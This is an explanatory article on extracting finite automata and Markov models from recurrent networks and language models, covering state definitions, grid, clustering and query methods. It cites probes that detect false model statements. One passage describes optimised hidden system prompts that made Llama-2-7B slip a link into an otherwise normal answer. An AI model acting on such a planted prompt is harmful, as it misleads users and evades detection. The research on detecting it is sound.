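# Extracting state models from neural networks to explain how their behaviour depends on internal state

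## What it means to extract a model of a network's internal states

Extracting a state model from a neural network means building a second, much smaller machine that imitates it. The network holds a long list of numbers that changes with every symbol or word it reads. The small machine has a limited number of states, perhaps five or five hundred, and rules for moving between them, so a person can draw it or a program can search it. *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Jacobsson's 2005 review of the early work, describes the aim as finding models, typically finite state machines, that "mimic the network to a satisfactory degree" while being more transparent. These two requirements conflict, since a very faithful copy can be as hard to read as the original. *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) traces the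 idea to a chapter in Marvin Minsky's 1967 textbook on computing machines. Extraction has been an active field since the early 1990s.

In computer security, "model extraction" means something else. RAND's *Model Extraction* describes an attack in which someone sends thousands of queries to a deployed model, collects the answers and trains a copycat on them at a fraction of the original cost. The attacker wants a working substitute and has no need to understand it. The analyst wants a simplification that explains the original. (The method of access doesn't always separate the two: some techniques for extracting automata also work purely by asking the network questions.)

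### Networks whose answers depend on the past

A neural network consists of many simple units, each of which computes one number from the numbers it receives. These numbers are the activations, and an activation vector is the list of them at some chosen place in the network at one moment. A network that processes sequences takes its input piece by piece: characters, words, or the word fragments that engineers call tokens. In the classic design, the recurrent neural network, a vector passes from each step to the next. Two equations describe it, as given by van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*:

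$$h_t = f_h(h_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad y_t = f_y(h_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the symbol at step $t$, $h_t$ is the activation vector after that symbol, and $y_t$ is the output. The functions $f_h$ and $f_y$ stay fixed once training ends, but $h_{t-1}$ can still vary, so the same symbol can produce different outputs.

Some tasks require a network to respond differently to the same input depending on the inputs that came before it. In the streaming parity task, which van Rossem and Saxe studied, a network reads zeros and ones and must output 0 when the number of ones so far is even and 1 when it is odd. The correct output is therefore 1 after the first "1" and 0 after the second.

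Transformers, the design behind current language models, have no single vector that passes along in this way. The computation at each token draws on vectors from earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention, so the reply to a question can still depend on everything earlier in the conversation. The vectors are also very large. A single token in Llama-7b, a small model from Meta, has 131,072 numbers, 4,096 in each of 32 layers, according to *LUNA* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2023), which presents a framework for extracting state models from language models.

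### A device that fails after the second r

A hypothetical device reads two symbols, q and r. It should answer "yes" to every q, and it gives no reply to r. Because of a fault, it answers "no" to every q after it has read r twice.

A tester who tries q, then qq, then rq, then qqqrqqq gets "yes" every time. Every test that contains at most one r passes, however long it is. The shortest input that exposes the fault is rrq. A diagram of the device needs only three states, here numbered by how many times the device has read r:

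| State | r read so far | Next state after q | Next state after r | Answer to q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | one | 1 | 2 | yes |
| 2 | two or more | 2 | 2 | no |

The fault is the last entry in the last row. The path from state 0 to state 2 gives an input that triggers it, so nobody has to guess one.

Random inputs would quickly reveal this device's fault, because 968 of the 1,024 possible strings of ten symbols contain a q somewhere after the second r. Testing can miss the fault when r is rare in the inputs testers think of, or when the fault needs forty r's instead of two. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of a box with two buttons and a light. After an hour of pressing, button 1 seems to turn the light on and button 0 to turn it off. A different box would behave the same way until someone pressed button 1 four times in a row. Without an upper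 limit on the number of states, no amount of pressing can rule out the second box.

If a device has at most $K$ states, trying every sequence of $K$ steps, with a reset before each, visits every reachable state, because each one lies fewer than $K$ steps from the start. For the q/r device $K$ is 3, so the eight strings of three symbols are enough. A two-button machine with 100 states needs $2^{100}$ strings, about $10^{30}$. A neural network on a computer also has a limited number of states, since the computer stores each number with finitely many digits, but the limit is too large to be useful. At 16 bits per number, the 131,072 activations of one Llama token allow $2^{2{,}097{,}152}$ combinations.

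An analyst who can read the device's internal counter needs six trials to find every value it can reach. From the starting value, q changes nothing and r produces a second value. From the second value, q changes nothing and r produces a third. From the third, neither symbol changes anything. The analyst can then stop, because every further input stays within these three values. An analyst who saw only the device's answers would have no reason to distinguish state 0 from state 1, and no rule for when to stop.

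Van Rossem and Saxe extract an automaton from a recurrent network by treating each distinct activation vector as a state and following every symbol from it. Two input sequences count as reaching the same state if they lead to the same vector, because the network must then respond identically to any later input. They trained a network on all parity strings of up to ten symbols and extracted an automaton at each pass through the data. The automaton first grew into a tree that fitted the training examples. Its states then merged until only finitely many remained, and at that point the network began to handle strings far longer than any in training (they tested up to 10,000 symbols). The extracted automaton therefore accounted for the network's success on longer strings, which the short training strings alone could not explain.

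Van Rossem and Saxe note that different inputs seem unlikely to reach the same point in a high-dimensional space by chance, and they attribute the mergers to training, which moves nearby vectors together. In most networks the vectors don't match exactly, so the analyst has to decide which ones are similar enough to count as the same.

### States, traces and machines

A concrete state is the vector of activations that a network holds at one step. Suppose the q/r device were a network with two units, whose concrete states were (0.11, 0.92) after q, (0.13, 0.90) after qq and (0.58, 0.41) after r. An abstract state is a group of concrete states that the analyst treats as one. Wang and colleagues describe a method from the 1990s that replaces each activation above 0.5 with a 1 and every other activation with a 0, then groups vectors that have the same code. In the example, the states after q and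 qq share the code 01, while the state after r gets the code 10.

A trace is the sequence of states a network passes through while it processes or writes one text. If the q/r device starts in state 0 and reads qrqqrqrq, its abstract trace, recorded after each symbol, is 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2.

A finite automaton is a machine with finitely many states that moves between them according to the symbol it reads. Formally, it consists of an alphabet of symbols, a set of states, a starting state, a set of final states (in which it accepts the input as valid) and a rule that gives the next state for each pair of state and symbol. Some versions, like the parity machine, attach an output to each state instead of marking some as final. The automaton is deterministic if the rule gives exactly one next state for each pair.

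A Markov chain also has states, but it replaces the symbols with probabilities. The probability of each next state depends only on the current one. Analysts usually estimate the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$ by dividing the number of such moves by the total number of moves out of state $i$. In the trace above, counting from the starting state, one of the two moves out of state 0 returns to it, so the probability of staying is 1/2. One of the three moves out of state 1 goes to state 2, a probability of 1/3, and all three moves out of state 2 return to it, a probability of 1. The chain shows that the device never recovers once it reaches state 2, but not that r is the cause, because it leaves out the symbols. Leaving them out also means that the chain doesn't need a separate arrow for every symbol, which matters when the alphabet is a language model's vocabulary of tens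 of thousands of tokens.

In a hidden Markov model (HMM), an observer cannot see the states and has to infer them from the observations they produce. Someone who hears only the q/r device's answers has to do the same, because a "yes" could come from either state 0 or state 1. The model therefore includes the probability of each possible observation in each hidden state. When Song and colleagues fit HMMs to language models, they use the abstract states as the observations, and the fitting procedure infers a further set of hidden states that produce them.

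A probe is a small classifier trained to read one property, such as whether a statement is true, from a network's activations, usually at one position. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a detector separates two kinds of case. It is the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, if a detector of false answers gives two false answers scores of 0.9 and 0.4 and two true answers scores of 0.5 and 0.1, it ranks three of the four false-true pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75.

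### The common procedure

Most methods that start from recorded activations follow the same outline. The analyst runs the network on many inputs and records its concrete states at every step. These are grouped into abstract states with a grid or a clustering algorithm, often after the vectors are compressed to fewer dimensions. The analyst then connects the abstract states by following the traces from one to the next, and labels each state or transition with a score for some property of interest, such as truthfulness. After checking how well the resulting model agrees with the network, the analyst can use it, for instance, to flag an answer whose trace passes through states that earlier went with false answers. Wang and colleagues find that most of the earlier work on recurrent networks records, groups and connects states in this way, then reduces the diagram to the fewest states that preserve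 its behaviour. The labelling step, which Song and colleagues call "semantics binding", matters more for language models, where a cluster of activations has no obvious meaning. *PoLLMgraph* (2024), a method for detecting false statements by language models, compresses the vectors and then tries both a grid and a clustering algorithm. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) still follows this outline, sorting a transformer's activations into four clusters, counting the moves between them and comparing the counts with an HMM whose transition probabilities are known.

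The extracted model depends on how the analyst groups the states. States 0 and 1 of the q/r device give the same answer to q, so an analyst might reasonably merge them. On r, the merged state then sometimes leads back to itself and sometimes to state 2, which makes a deterministic device look random. Wang and colleagues warn of this effect when the number of clusters is too small. Their own diagrams keep only the most frequent move for each state and symbol, which could make the result more misleading here. If the analyst records ten sequences, nine with a single r and one with two, the merged state leads back to itself ten times on r and to state 2 once. The rule discards the move to state 2, so the fault disappears from the diagram. The fault would also be missing, under any grouping, if none of the recorded sequences contained a second r.

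How good an extracted model is depends on its purpose. Song and colleagues divide the earlier work on recurrent networks into studies that build a transparent substitute for the network's decisions and studies that use the traces to learn about one property, such as robustness or privacy. The only aim of the first kind is fidelity, meaning how closely the extracted model agrees with its network. For the second, a less faithful model is good enough if its states still separate good behaviour from bad.

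### Output tests and probes

In the related-work section of *LUNA*, Song and colleagues use the phrase "holistic model extraction and stateful analysis" to distinguish their framework from two studies that also look inside language models. In the first, *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Azaria and Mitchell gave a model true and false statements on six topics, recorded the activations of one layer and trained a classifier to tell the two kinds apart. On topics left out of its training, the classifier's accuracy averaged 71% to 83%, depending on the model. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), which re-examines this work, calls the classifier a probe. In the second study, *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), Li, Patel and colleagues located attention heads (small components of a transformer) whose activations differ between true and false statements,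 and shifted those activations while the model wrote its answers. This raised the truthfulness of Alpaca, a variant of Llama, from 32.5% to 65.1% on a benchmark of misleading questions.

"Holistic" is therefore Song and colleagues' own description of their work, and one of the advantages they list is doubtful. They write that their method can monitor a model word by word, whereas the other two analyse the output only once it is complete. But Azaria and Mitchell propose running their classifier alongside the model's output, and Li and colleagues' intervention acts on every token as the model generates it.

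Extraction from recorded activations uses a network's internal states, whereas output-level testing uses only its answers to chosen inputs. A probe also uses internal states, but an extracted model adds information about which state follows which. For example, a probe on the q/r device that predicts the answer to the next q would correctly give "yes" in both state 0 and state 1, but its output would not show that state 1 is one r away from failure. A probe for the number of r's so far would distinguish all three states, but someone would first have to suspect that the number of r's mattered.

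## What counts as a state in a recurrent network and in a transformer

The three states of the q/r device came from counting r's, which requires knowing how the device is built. Automata theory defines states without that knowledge. A history is everything the machine has read so far, and a continuation is any sequence, of any length, that it might read next. Two histories lead to the same state if and only if the machine gives the same responses to every possible continuation after either history.

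The q/r device responds identically to any continuation after q and after qq, so these histories share a state. It answers "yes" to a q after either the empty history or a single r, but these two histories are in different states because the continuation rq ends in "yes" after the empty history and in "no" after one r. After rr, the device answers "no" to a single q, and further r's change nothing. The definition therefore gives exactly the three states in the table. States 0 and 1 cannot be merged, since one continuation with different responses is enough to separate two histories.

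*Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models* (Park and Choi, 2026) sets out the classical result behind this definition, the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which applies to machines that accept or reject strings. If the definition sorts histories into finitely many groups, a finite automaton can decide which strings to accept, and the smallest such automaton has one state per group. In the paper's parity example, the strings 10110 and 1 lead to the same state because both contain an odd number of ones.

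The groups form a working machine because each group and symbol lead to a single next group. Suppose two histories belong to the same group, and the machine reads the symbol a after each. Any continuation w of the longer histories is the continuation aw of the original ones, so the responses still agree and the longer histories also share a group.

Some machines have infinitely many groups. Suppose a device outputs "yes" exactly when it has read as many q's as r's. After m q's, it takes exactly m r's for the device to output "yes" again, so each m is a separate state and no finite automaton can match the device.

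Testing alone cannot establish that the definition is met, because there are infinitely many continuations. An analyst who can inspect a network's internals can instead look for something that guarantees the definition is met.

### The vector of a recurrent network

In a recurrent network, the activation vector counts as a state because it determines how the network will respond to any later symbols. Each new vector depends only on the previous one and the next symbol, $h_{t+1} = g(h_t, x_{t+1})$, and each output depends only on the current vector. If two histories leave the network with the same vector $h$, then a next symbol $a$ takes both to $g(h, a)$ and produces the same output. The same holds for every symbol after that, so an analyst who knows $h$ doesn't need the history to predict the network's outputs on any continuation.

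The state vector has to include every number the network carries forward. In *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs*, Oren, Hassid and colleagues (2024) give a general form in which each layer has its own hidden state, so for a network with several recurrent layers the analyst must join these states into one vector.

Equal vectors always lead to the same behaviour on the same later inputs, but different vectors can too, like those after q and qq in the earlier example. Extraction is largely a search for such vectors. The analyst chooses how finely to divide them, and an objection that John Kolen raised in the 1990s stems from this choice.

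### Why the latest vector of a transformer is not enough

A transformer also has a vector for its latest token, and it is tempting to treat that vector as $h_t$. At each layer, the model multiplies every token's vector by fixed tables of numbers to get three further vectors, called the query, the key and the value. It then processes the latest token as follows:

1. The layer compares the token's query with the keys of all tokens so far, including its own, which gives a set of weights that add up to 1.
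2. It averages the values of those tokens using the weights, and adds the result to the token's vector.
3. A small network transforms this vector on its own and passes it to the next layer.

After the last layer, the model turns the latest token's final vector into a probability for every possible next token. That vector is sufficient for this prediction, because the probabilities depend on it alone, but it is not an input when the model processes the next token. The new token's vector starts as its entry in a fixed table, and every layer updates it using the keys and values of all the earlier tokens.

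Two texts can therefore give a transformer the same latest vector but lead to different answers to the next token, as a toy example with one layer shows. Its vector for each token has two numbers. The first is 1 for an r and 0 for a q, and the second is the share of r's in the text so far, which attention computes by averaging with equal weights. The latest vector is (1, 1/2) after both qr and qrqr. If the next token is q, the new vector is (0, 1/3) in the first case and (0, 2/5) in the second. The q/r device would answer "yes" to this q in the first case and "no" in the second, and the toy transformer could do the same by answering "no" whenever the share exceeds 0.35. An analyst who had recorded only the shared vector could not have predicted which answer was coming.

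Oren and colleagues write the missing part as a state that gains a row with each token. If $k_t$ and $v_t$ are the key and value of token $t$ at some layer, then

$$K_t = \begin{pmatrix} K_{t-1} \\ k_t \end{pmatrix}, \qquad V_t = \begin{pmatrix} V_{t-1} \\ v_t \end{pmatrix}.$$

A transformer is then a recurrent network whose state has no fixed size. *Bottlenecked Transformers* (Oomerjee, Fountas and colleagues, 2025) proves that the stored keys and values of all layers, together with the final vector of the latest token, contain everything about the text so far that affects the text to come. The final vector matters only for the next token. The paper also points out that a recurrent network has to compress its past at every step to fit a fixed size, whereas a transformer does not. Different histories are therefore less likely to lead to the same state in a transformer.

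In Gemma 3-4B, a small model from Google, the stored keys and values take up 136 kilobytes per token, and over 100 megabytes after a conversation of 20 turns, according to *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). But they contain no information beyond the text itself, because the model computes them from the text by fixed rules. When Qasim and colleagues removed them from six models and recomputed everything from scratch, the models generated exactly the same 30 tokens as before. The text so far is therefore a complete description of the state for anyone who has the model.

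The toy transformer gives two texts the same vector because it ignores token positions and weights all tokens equally. Real transformers almost never give two texts the same vector. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that if a model starts from random weights and undergoes ordinary training, different texts give different vectors at the latest token with probability 1. They ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two texts with the same vector. Two texts can still share a vector if, for instance, engineers round the numbers coarsely or give two tokens the same starting vector.

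In principle, the latest vector therefore identifies the whole text, which determines the transformer's future behaviour. In practice, the vector still doesn't work as a state, because grouping nearby vectors loses the small differences that identify the text. The result also rules out the method that van Rossem and Saxe used on recurrent networks, because counting every distinct vector as a state would give a transformer one state per text.

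### The whole context as the state

Taking the text itself as the state gives an exact model. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) shows that any language model with a finite vocabulary and a finite context window (the most tokens it can take in at once) is equivalent to a Markov chain. Each state is a possible context. Each transition adds a token to the context and drops the oldest token if the window is full. The probability of the transition is the probability the model gives the added token.

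With a vocabulary of $T$ tokens and a window of $K$, the number of states is

$$T + T^2 + \dots + T^K = \frac{T\,(T^K - 1)}{T - 1}.$$

A transformer with two tokens, 0 and 1, and a context window of three has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states, one for each context of one to three tokens. It can move from 10 to 100 or 101, and from 101 to 010 or 011, because the first digit drops out once the window is full. Zekri and colleagues trained a small transformer on a sequence of 40 such digits and filled in the 14 × 14 table of transition probabilities by prompting it with every context. Only 28 of the 196 entries can be above zero, two for each state.

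Even a vocabulary of 100 words and a context window of ten words give about $10^{20}$ states. A program that tried a million contexts per second would take about three million years to try them all. For GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, Zekri and colleagues put the number of possible moves between states at about $10^{9632}$, compared with $5 \times 10^{11}$ tokens of training text.

Recording only the contexts that occur doesn't help, because the resulting chain would just be the recorded texts in another format. Until the window is full, each token makes the context longer, so a text never visits the same state twice. Unless two recorded texts began identically, the analyst would count only one move out of each state and give it a probability of 1.

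The chain is still useful in theory because it shows what a smaller model loses. It has the Markov property because each state contains all of the past that the language model can use. Once an analyst replaces the context with something smaller, the property becomes an assumption. Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026) test this assumption for their own states in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*.

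### What researchers record instead

Researchers usually settle for part of the full state. The table compares common choices for Llama-7b after it has processed 1,000 tokens.

| What counts as the state | Numbers in it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| One layer at the latest token | 4,096 | The other layers, and the keys and values of earlier tokens |
| All layers at the latest token | 131,072 | The keys and values of earlier tokens |
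| One layer at the last token of the latest sentence | 4,096 | The same as for one layer, and all steps within sentences |
| All stored keys and values | about 262 million | Only the final vector, which the very next token depends on |

The first three all keep some of the past, because attention has already copied it into the latest vector, but the analyst has no guarantee that the copied part is the part that will matter.

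Song and colleagues record the outputs of all the layers at every token. These outputs determine nearly all the keys and values that the latest token adds to the store, but not those already in it. When they divide the space with a grid, they also join the vectors of several successive tokens into one state, so that it includes some information from the recent past. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) keeps a separate vector for every layer and step, on the grounds that coarse summaries can smooth out changes confined to a few layers or steps.

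Recording one vector per sentence makes traces much shorter. Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, take the final layer's vector after each sentence. They found that most changes from one token to the next are small and reflect grammar, while changes from sentence to sentence are far larger. Harrasse and colleagues also record one vector per sentence, taken at the last token from one selected layer. If the q/r device read a "sentence" that contained two r's, this kind of trace would go from state 0 to state 2, skipping state 1.

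Another drawback of the final layer is that the model never uses its output directly when processing later tokens. Carson and Reisizadeh then compress each vector from at least 2,048 numbers to 40, which keeps about half of the variance. The discarded half could still matter, because variance doesn't measure effect on the model's behaviour. For example, a rarely used direction could be the one that separates a normal state from a faulty one.

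Some evidence suggests that a transformer can perform nearly as well with a smaller state. Oren and colleagues limited how many tokens' keys and values a model could keep, and at each step beyond the limit they dropped the token that received the least attention. Three models predicted the text of books almost as well with 512 tokens as with 4,096. The models needed half of the full store to answer questions about research papers nearly as well. Both tests measure average performance, which is a more lenient standard than the strict definition of a state, because a single question about a dropped token could show that the full and reduced states are different.

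### When the output reveals the state

If the text is a complete description of the state, someone who sees all the text should be able to work out the state. Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024), in *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, made this precise with a notion from control theory. A system is observable if an outsider can determine its internal state from its inputs and outputs. (The "feelings" in the title are internal trajectories that an outsider cannot observe. A later version, *Observability of Latent States in Generative AI Models* (2025), moves the discussion of that definition to an appendix.)

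The proof relies on the outsider seeing every token the model outputs. Suppose the context window holds four tokens and begins with a prompt that the outsider cannot see. Each output token enters the window and pushes out the oldest one, so after four steps the outsider knows all four. An outsider who knows the prompt knows the whole window from the start. With a copy of the model, the outsider can then recompute every activation. The theorem assumes that the model picks each token by a fixed rule, but the argument seems to work for random sampling too, because the outsider still sees each token.

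When an ordinary transformer's full text is visible, the text and the weights fully determine the recorded activations, so an extracted model can only make existing information easier to use.

A hidden system prompt breaks the guarantee. A system prompt is text that a provider places before the conversation, often hidden from the user. In the analysis by Liu and colleagues, the visible tokens never push it out, however long the output grows. The researchers tried 100 one-token system prompts on GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B and compared up to 100 tokens of output. In the worst cases, about 35% of the internal trajectories in GPT-2 and 20% in Llama-2-7B produced identical text. With a user prompt designed to expose the differences, the largest group with identical output in GPT-2 fell to about 1% of 1,000 system prompts, which still could not be told apart.

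The same team also built system prompts from vectors that match no actual word, designed to delay the point at which outputs differ. When asked whether large language models are dangerous, Llama-2-7B began with the same definition of a language model under a harmless prompt and a manipulated one, but under the manipulated prompt it then told the reader to visit a link. Comparing only the opening words would have shown no difference, although the internal states differed from the start. The guarantee can also fail if a model feeds continuous vectors back to itself instead of visible tokens. Liu and colleagues prove that some such models would produce the same visible output forever, whatever state they started in.

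In these experiments the models always chose the most probable token, which hides differences in the underlying probabilities. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues from vectors to output probabilities. It implies that two different system prompts made of ordinary tokens would almost surely give different probabilities, even where the top token is the same. An outsider who saw the exact probabilities could therefore tell the prompts apart in principle, though computers store these numbers with limited precision.

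### States that are the same for a purpose

This extension also makes the strict definition of a state almost useless for transformers. If exact probabilities have to agree, hardly any two contexts lead to the same state. Even if only the chosen tokens have to agree, few contexts share a state, because a continuation can include a request to repeat the earlier text.

Park and Choi propose that equivalence is always relative to a model's current weights $\theta$, a set of contexts $\Gamma$ and a target computation $f$, which the analyst selects. Two inputs $x$ and $x'$ are equivalent if

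$$\rho_f(f_\theta(x; c)) = \rho_f(f_\theta(x'; c)) \quad \text{for every } c \in \Gamma.$$

The function $\rho_f$ keeps only the part of the outcome that matters, such as a yes-or-no decision. The strict definition is the special case where the inputs are histories, the contexts are all possible continuations, and the outcome is acceptance or rejection. Park and Choi present automata as a precedent for their idea but do not claim that transformers are automata.

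In one experiment, seven language models learned from examples to label multiples of 2 and 5 "positive" and multiples of 3 "negative", without seeing any multiples of 4. The models generally extended "positive" to multiples of 4. When new examples labelled those "negative", accuracy fell more on the other even numbers than on multiples of 5. This fits the idea that the models treated even numbers as one type, but the experiment measured only behaviour and did not look for a shared state in the activations.

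A relative definition of state lets the analyst ignore differences that don't matter when extracting a model. But if "the same" means "within some tolerance", the groups are no longer clear-cut. With a tolerance of 0.05, probabilities of 0.50 and 0.54 count as the same, and so do 0.54 and 0.58, but 0.50 and 0.58 do not. The analyst then has to choose where to draw the boundary.

The other difficulty is that groups chosen for a purpose may not form a deterministic machine. If the only continuation that counts is a single q, states 0 and 1 of the q/r device are equivalent, and merging them again makes the device's moves on r look random. To be sure that each symbol leads from a group to a single next group, the analyst has to follow a rule: whenever a continuation counts, so does that continuation with any symbol placed in front. If q counts, then so does every string that ends in q, including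 rq, which separates the two states again.

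## Extracting a finite automaton by questioning the network

The simplest way to divide a network's activations into states is with a grid. In *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, Omlin and Giles (1996) split the output range of each recurrent unit, 0 to 1, into $m$ equal intervals. This gives $m^n$ cells for a network with $n$ units, and they treated all the activation vectors in a cell as one abstract state.

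Their program starts from the network's initial vector and feeds in each symbol in turn. If the new vector falls into a cell that no earlier string has reached, the program adds a state to the automaton. Otherwise it only adds an arrow to the existing state. It repeats this from every new state, shortest strings first, until no arrow leads to a new cell. The first vector to reach a cell represents it, and the program doesn't explore from later ones. In a worked example with two units and three intervals per unit, the search visits six of the nine cells. A standard procedure then merges the states that behave identically, leaving a four-state automaton that accepts every string without three 0s in a row.

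Different grids can give different automata. Omlin and Giles trained networks of eight units on strings labelled by a random ten-state automaton, tried two to ten intervals per unit, and discarded any extracted automaton that misclassified a training string. The smallest remaining automaton was generally the most accurate. After training on 1,000 strings, the networks misclassified an average of 4.59% of random strings of 1,000 symbols, while the smallest automata misclassified 0.02%. Although these automata recover the language well, they explain the networks poorly, because they correctly classify nearly all the strings that the networks get wrong.

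The number of cells also grows very quickly as units are added. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) tried the grid on larger networks. Even with only two intervals per unit, the grid for the smallest network had $2^{50}$ cells. The search was incomplete after 1,000 seconds. The unfinished automata often had more than 60,000 states, yet almost no string of 1,000 symbols had a complete path through them.

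Clustering avoids empty cells by placing the boundaries where the recorded vectors are. The usual algorithm, k-means, needs the number of clusters in advance and groups vectors only by distance. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, used k-means as a baseline on the Tomita languages, a standard benchmark of seven simple sets of two-symbol strings. With 20 clusters, k-means recovered six of the languages. On the seventh, its automaton was right 57% of the time, close to guessing, even though that language needs far fewer than 20 clusters.

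With both methods, the analyst fixes the boundaries before extraction begins. *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, by Jacobsson, Frank and Federici, describes a program that changes them during extraction. It starts with a single state and splits any state that leads to different outputs, or to different next states on the same symbol. It merges states that the recordings don't distinguish, and stops once the machine is deterministic. They applied it to a network with 1,000 recurrent units that predicted the next word in a 30-word artificial language. An early machine allowed a small chance that the sentence would end after "woman" at a point where the network never made that mistake. Further splitting is meant to remove such errors, but the final machine is deterministic only for the 200 recorded sentences.

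### Kolen's objection

In *Fool's Gold* (1993), Kolen argued that the extracted states might not exist in the network. Grouping nearby vectors assumes they will keep behaving alike, and in some networks they don't.

Kolen's example is a network of three units that runs without input and outputs A when its first unit is below zero and B otherwise. He ran it from 1,000 starting points within a ball of radius 0.01. Each unit's activation ranges from −1 to 1, so a grid with cells of that size would divide each range into about 100 intervals. After 17 steps, some of the runs output A and others B. By 50 steps, their states had spread across the whole attractor, the region in which the network's activity settles.

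In another of his examples, the state is a single number. Each step doubles it and keeps only the fractional part. The output is A below 1/3, B between 1/3 and 2/3, and C above 2/3. Whether it starts from 0.200 or 0.201, the system first outputs A, B, C, B, A, B, C. The eighth output is B in the first run and C in the second, because the gap between the two states has grown from 0.001 to 0.128. Smaller cells would only delay the split. An analyst who followed the moves between cells would see seemingly random transitions in a deterministic system, and could hardly tell whether it was a random machine with few states or a deterministic one with many.

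Kolen's second argument is that the number of regions an observer uses affects how complex a system appears. Suppose an observer watches a white dot on a spinning wheel and notes at regular intervals whether it is on the right (r) or the left (l). The record consists of runs such as rrrlll or rrrllll, in which the numbers of r's and l's differ by at most one. Across wheels of every speed, these runs form a context-free language that no finite automaton can recognise. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead, the runs contain three nearly equal counts. The language is then context-sensitive, a more complex class, although the dot moves as before. Kolen concludes that it is the "researcher's bias" that makes a system equivalent to a finite automaton.

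The wheel example is a weaker objection to extraction than it seems, because Kolen gets infinite languages only by pooling wheels of every speed. A single wheel produces at most three kinds of run with two regions, and at most seven with three regions. Kolen also accepts extraction as a way to design automata, where the engineer discards the network afterwards and its real dynamics don't matter. The automata that outperformed the networks they were extracted from suit this use well.

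Nor do all networks push nearby vectors apart. Omlin and Giles, in *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, set a network's weights by hand so that each unit stands for one state of a chosen automaton. Leaving aside the influence of other units, an active unit's output $x$ becomes

$$h(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{H(1-2x)/2}}$$

at the next step, where $H$ is the strength of the weights. If $H$ is above 4, repeated steps push $x$ towards one of two stable values, one low and one high. With $H = 7$, for example, an output that has slipped to 0.70 recovers to 0.80, 0.89, 0.94 and then 0.96. The paper proves that with large enough weights such a network follows its automaton on strings of any length. In a test with a 100-state automaton and 1,000 strings of 1,000 symbols, the network made no errors once $H$ exceeded 6.3.

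Training doesn't guarantee this stability. In the 1996 experiments, networks that misclassified only 0.84% of strings of up to 15 symbols misclassified 4.59% of strings of 1,000 symbols. Testing is therefore needed to establish whether a particular trained network behaves like a finite automaton.

### Asking the network which states differ

Weiss and colleagues use the network's answers to decide which states to separate. They use L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987 for learning an unknown automaton from two kinds of question. A membership query asks whether the unknown automaton accepts a given string. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed automaton is correct. If it isn't, the reply must include a counterexample, a string that the proposed and unknown automata classify differently.

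To run L* on the q/r device, say that the device accepts a string if it would answer "yes" to a q that came next. It then accepts strings with fewer than two r's and rejects all others. L* begins by asking about the empty string, q and r. The device accepts all three, so the first hypothesis has a single state and accepts everything. If the equivalence query returns the counterexample rr, L* takes the ending r from it and asks about every string again with that ending added:

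| String so far | Accepts it as it stands | Accepts it with r added | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | yes | yes | 0 |
| q | yes | yes | 0 |
| r | yes | no | 1 |
| rq | yes | no | 1 |
| rr | no | no | 2 |
| rrq | no | no | 2 |
| rrr | no | no | 2 |

Strings with the same answers share a state. The columns are a small sample of the continuations in the strict definition of a state, but two columns are enough here to give the correct three-state automaton. Without rr, or another string that contains two r's, L* would have stopped at one state.

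Membership queries are easy with a neural network, which simply classifies the string. Equivalence queries are the hard part, because nobody has the correct automaton to compare with. Weiss and colleagues approximate them as follows:

1. Divide the network's vectors into cells, beginning with a single cell, and build a second automaton from the cells as Omlin and Giles did.
2. Follow the L* hypothesis and the cell automaton in parallel from their starting states, shortest strings first.
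3. If the network and the hypothesis disagree about a string along the way, return that string to L* as a counterexample.
4. If two strings reach the same cell but different states of the hypothesis, find a continuation that the hypothesis accepts after only one of them, and run both extended strings through the network. If the network contradicts the hypothesis on either, return that string as a counterexample. Otherwise the cell is too coarse, so split it and start the comparison again.
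5. If no conflict remains, accept the hypothesis.

Each split normally adds just one cell, although the first one is deliberately more aggressive.

With a single cell, the one-state hypothesis for the q/r device passes the comparison almost at once, because the device accepts both q and r and both lead back to the same cell. To prevent this, Weiss and colleagues supply one accepted and one rejected string at the start. Every string this device rejects contains two r's, so anyone who can supply one has already found the fault.

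With a finer starting partition, the search could find the fault without help. Suppose the device is a network whose vector after r is in a different cell from its starting vector. The search would then continue from the new cell, reach rr and find that the network rejects a string that the hypothesis accepts.

### Perfect test scores on the wrong language

The method recovered all seven Tomita languages, each in under two seconds. Weiss and colleagues then trained 54 networks on random automata with five or ten states. For 36 of these networks, the method took at most 30 seconds to recover the exact automaton used to produce the training data.

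Three networks in the table each correctly classified all of their 20,000 to 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings. Extraction still found strings that they wrongly accept, but it ran for 400 seconds without reaching a final automaton.

| What the network should accept | Symbols | A string it wrongly accepts | States in the last automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple email addresses | 38 | 25.net | 134 |
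| The digits 1 to 5 in order, with letters mixed in | 31 | aca11 | 118 |
| Lists in a simple data format | 8 | [S, | 441 |

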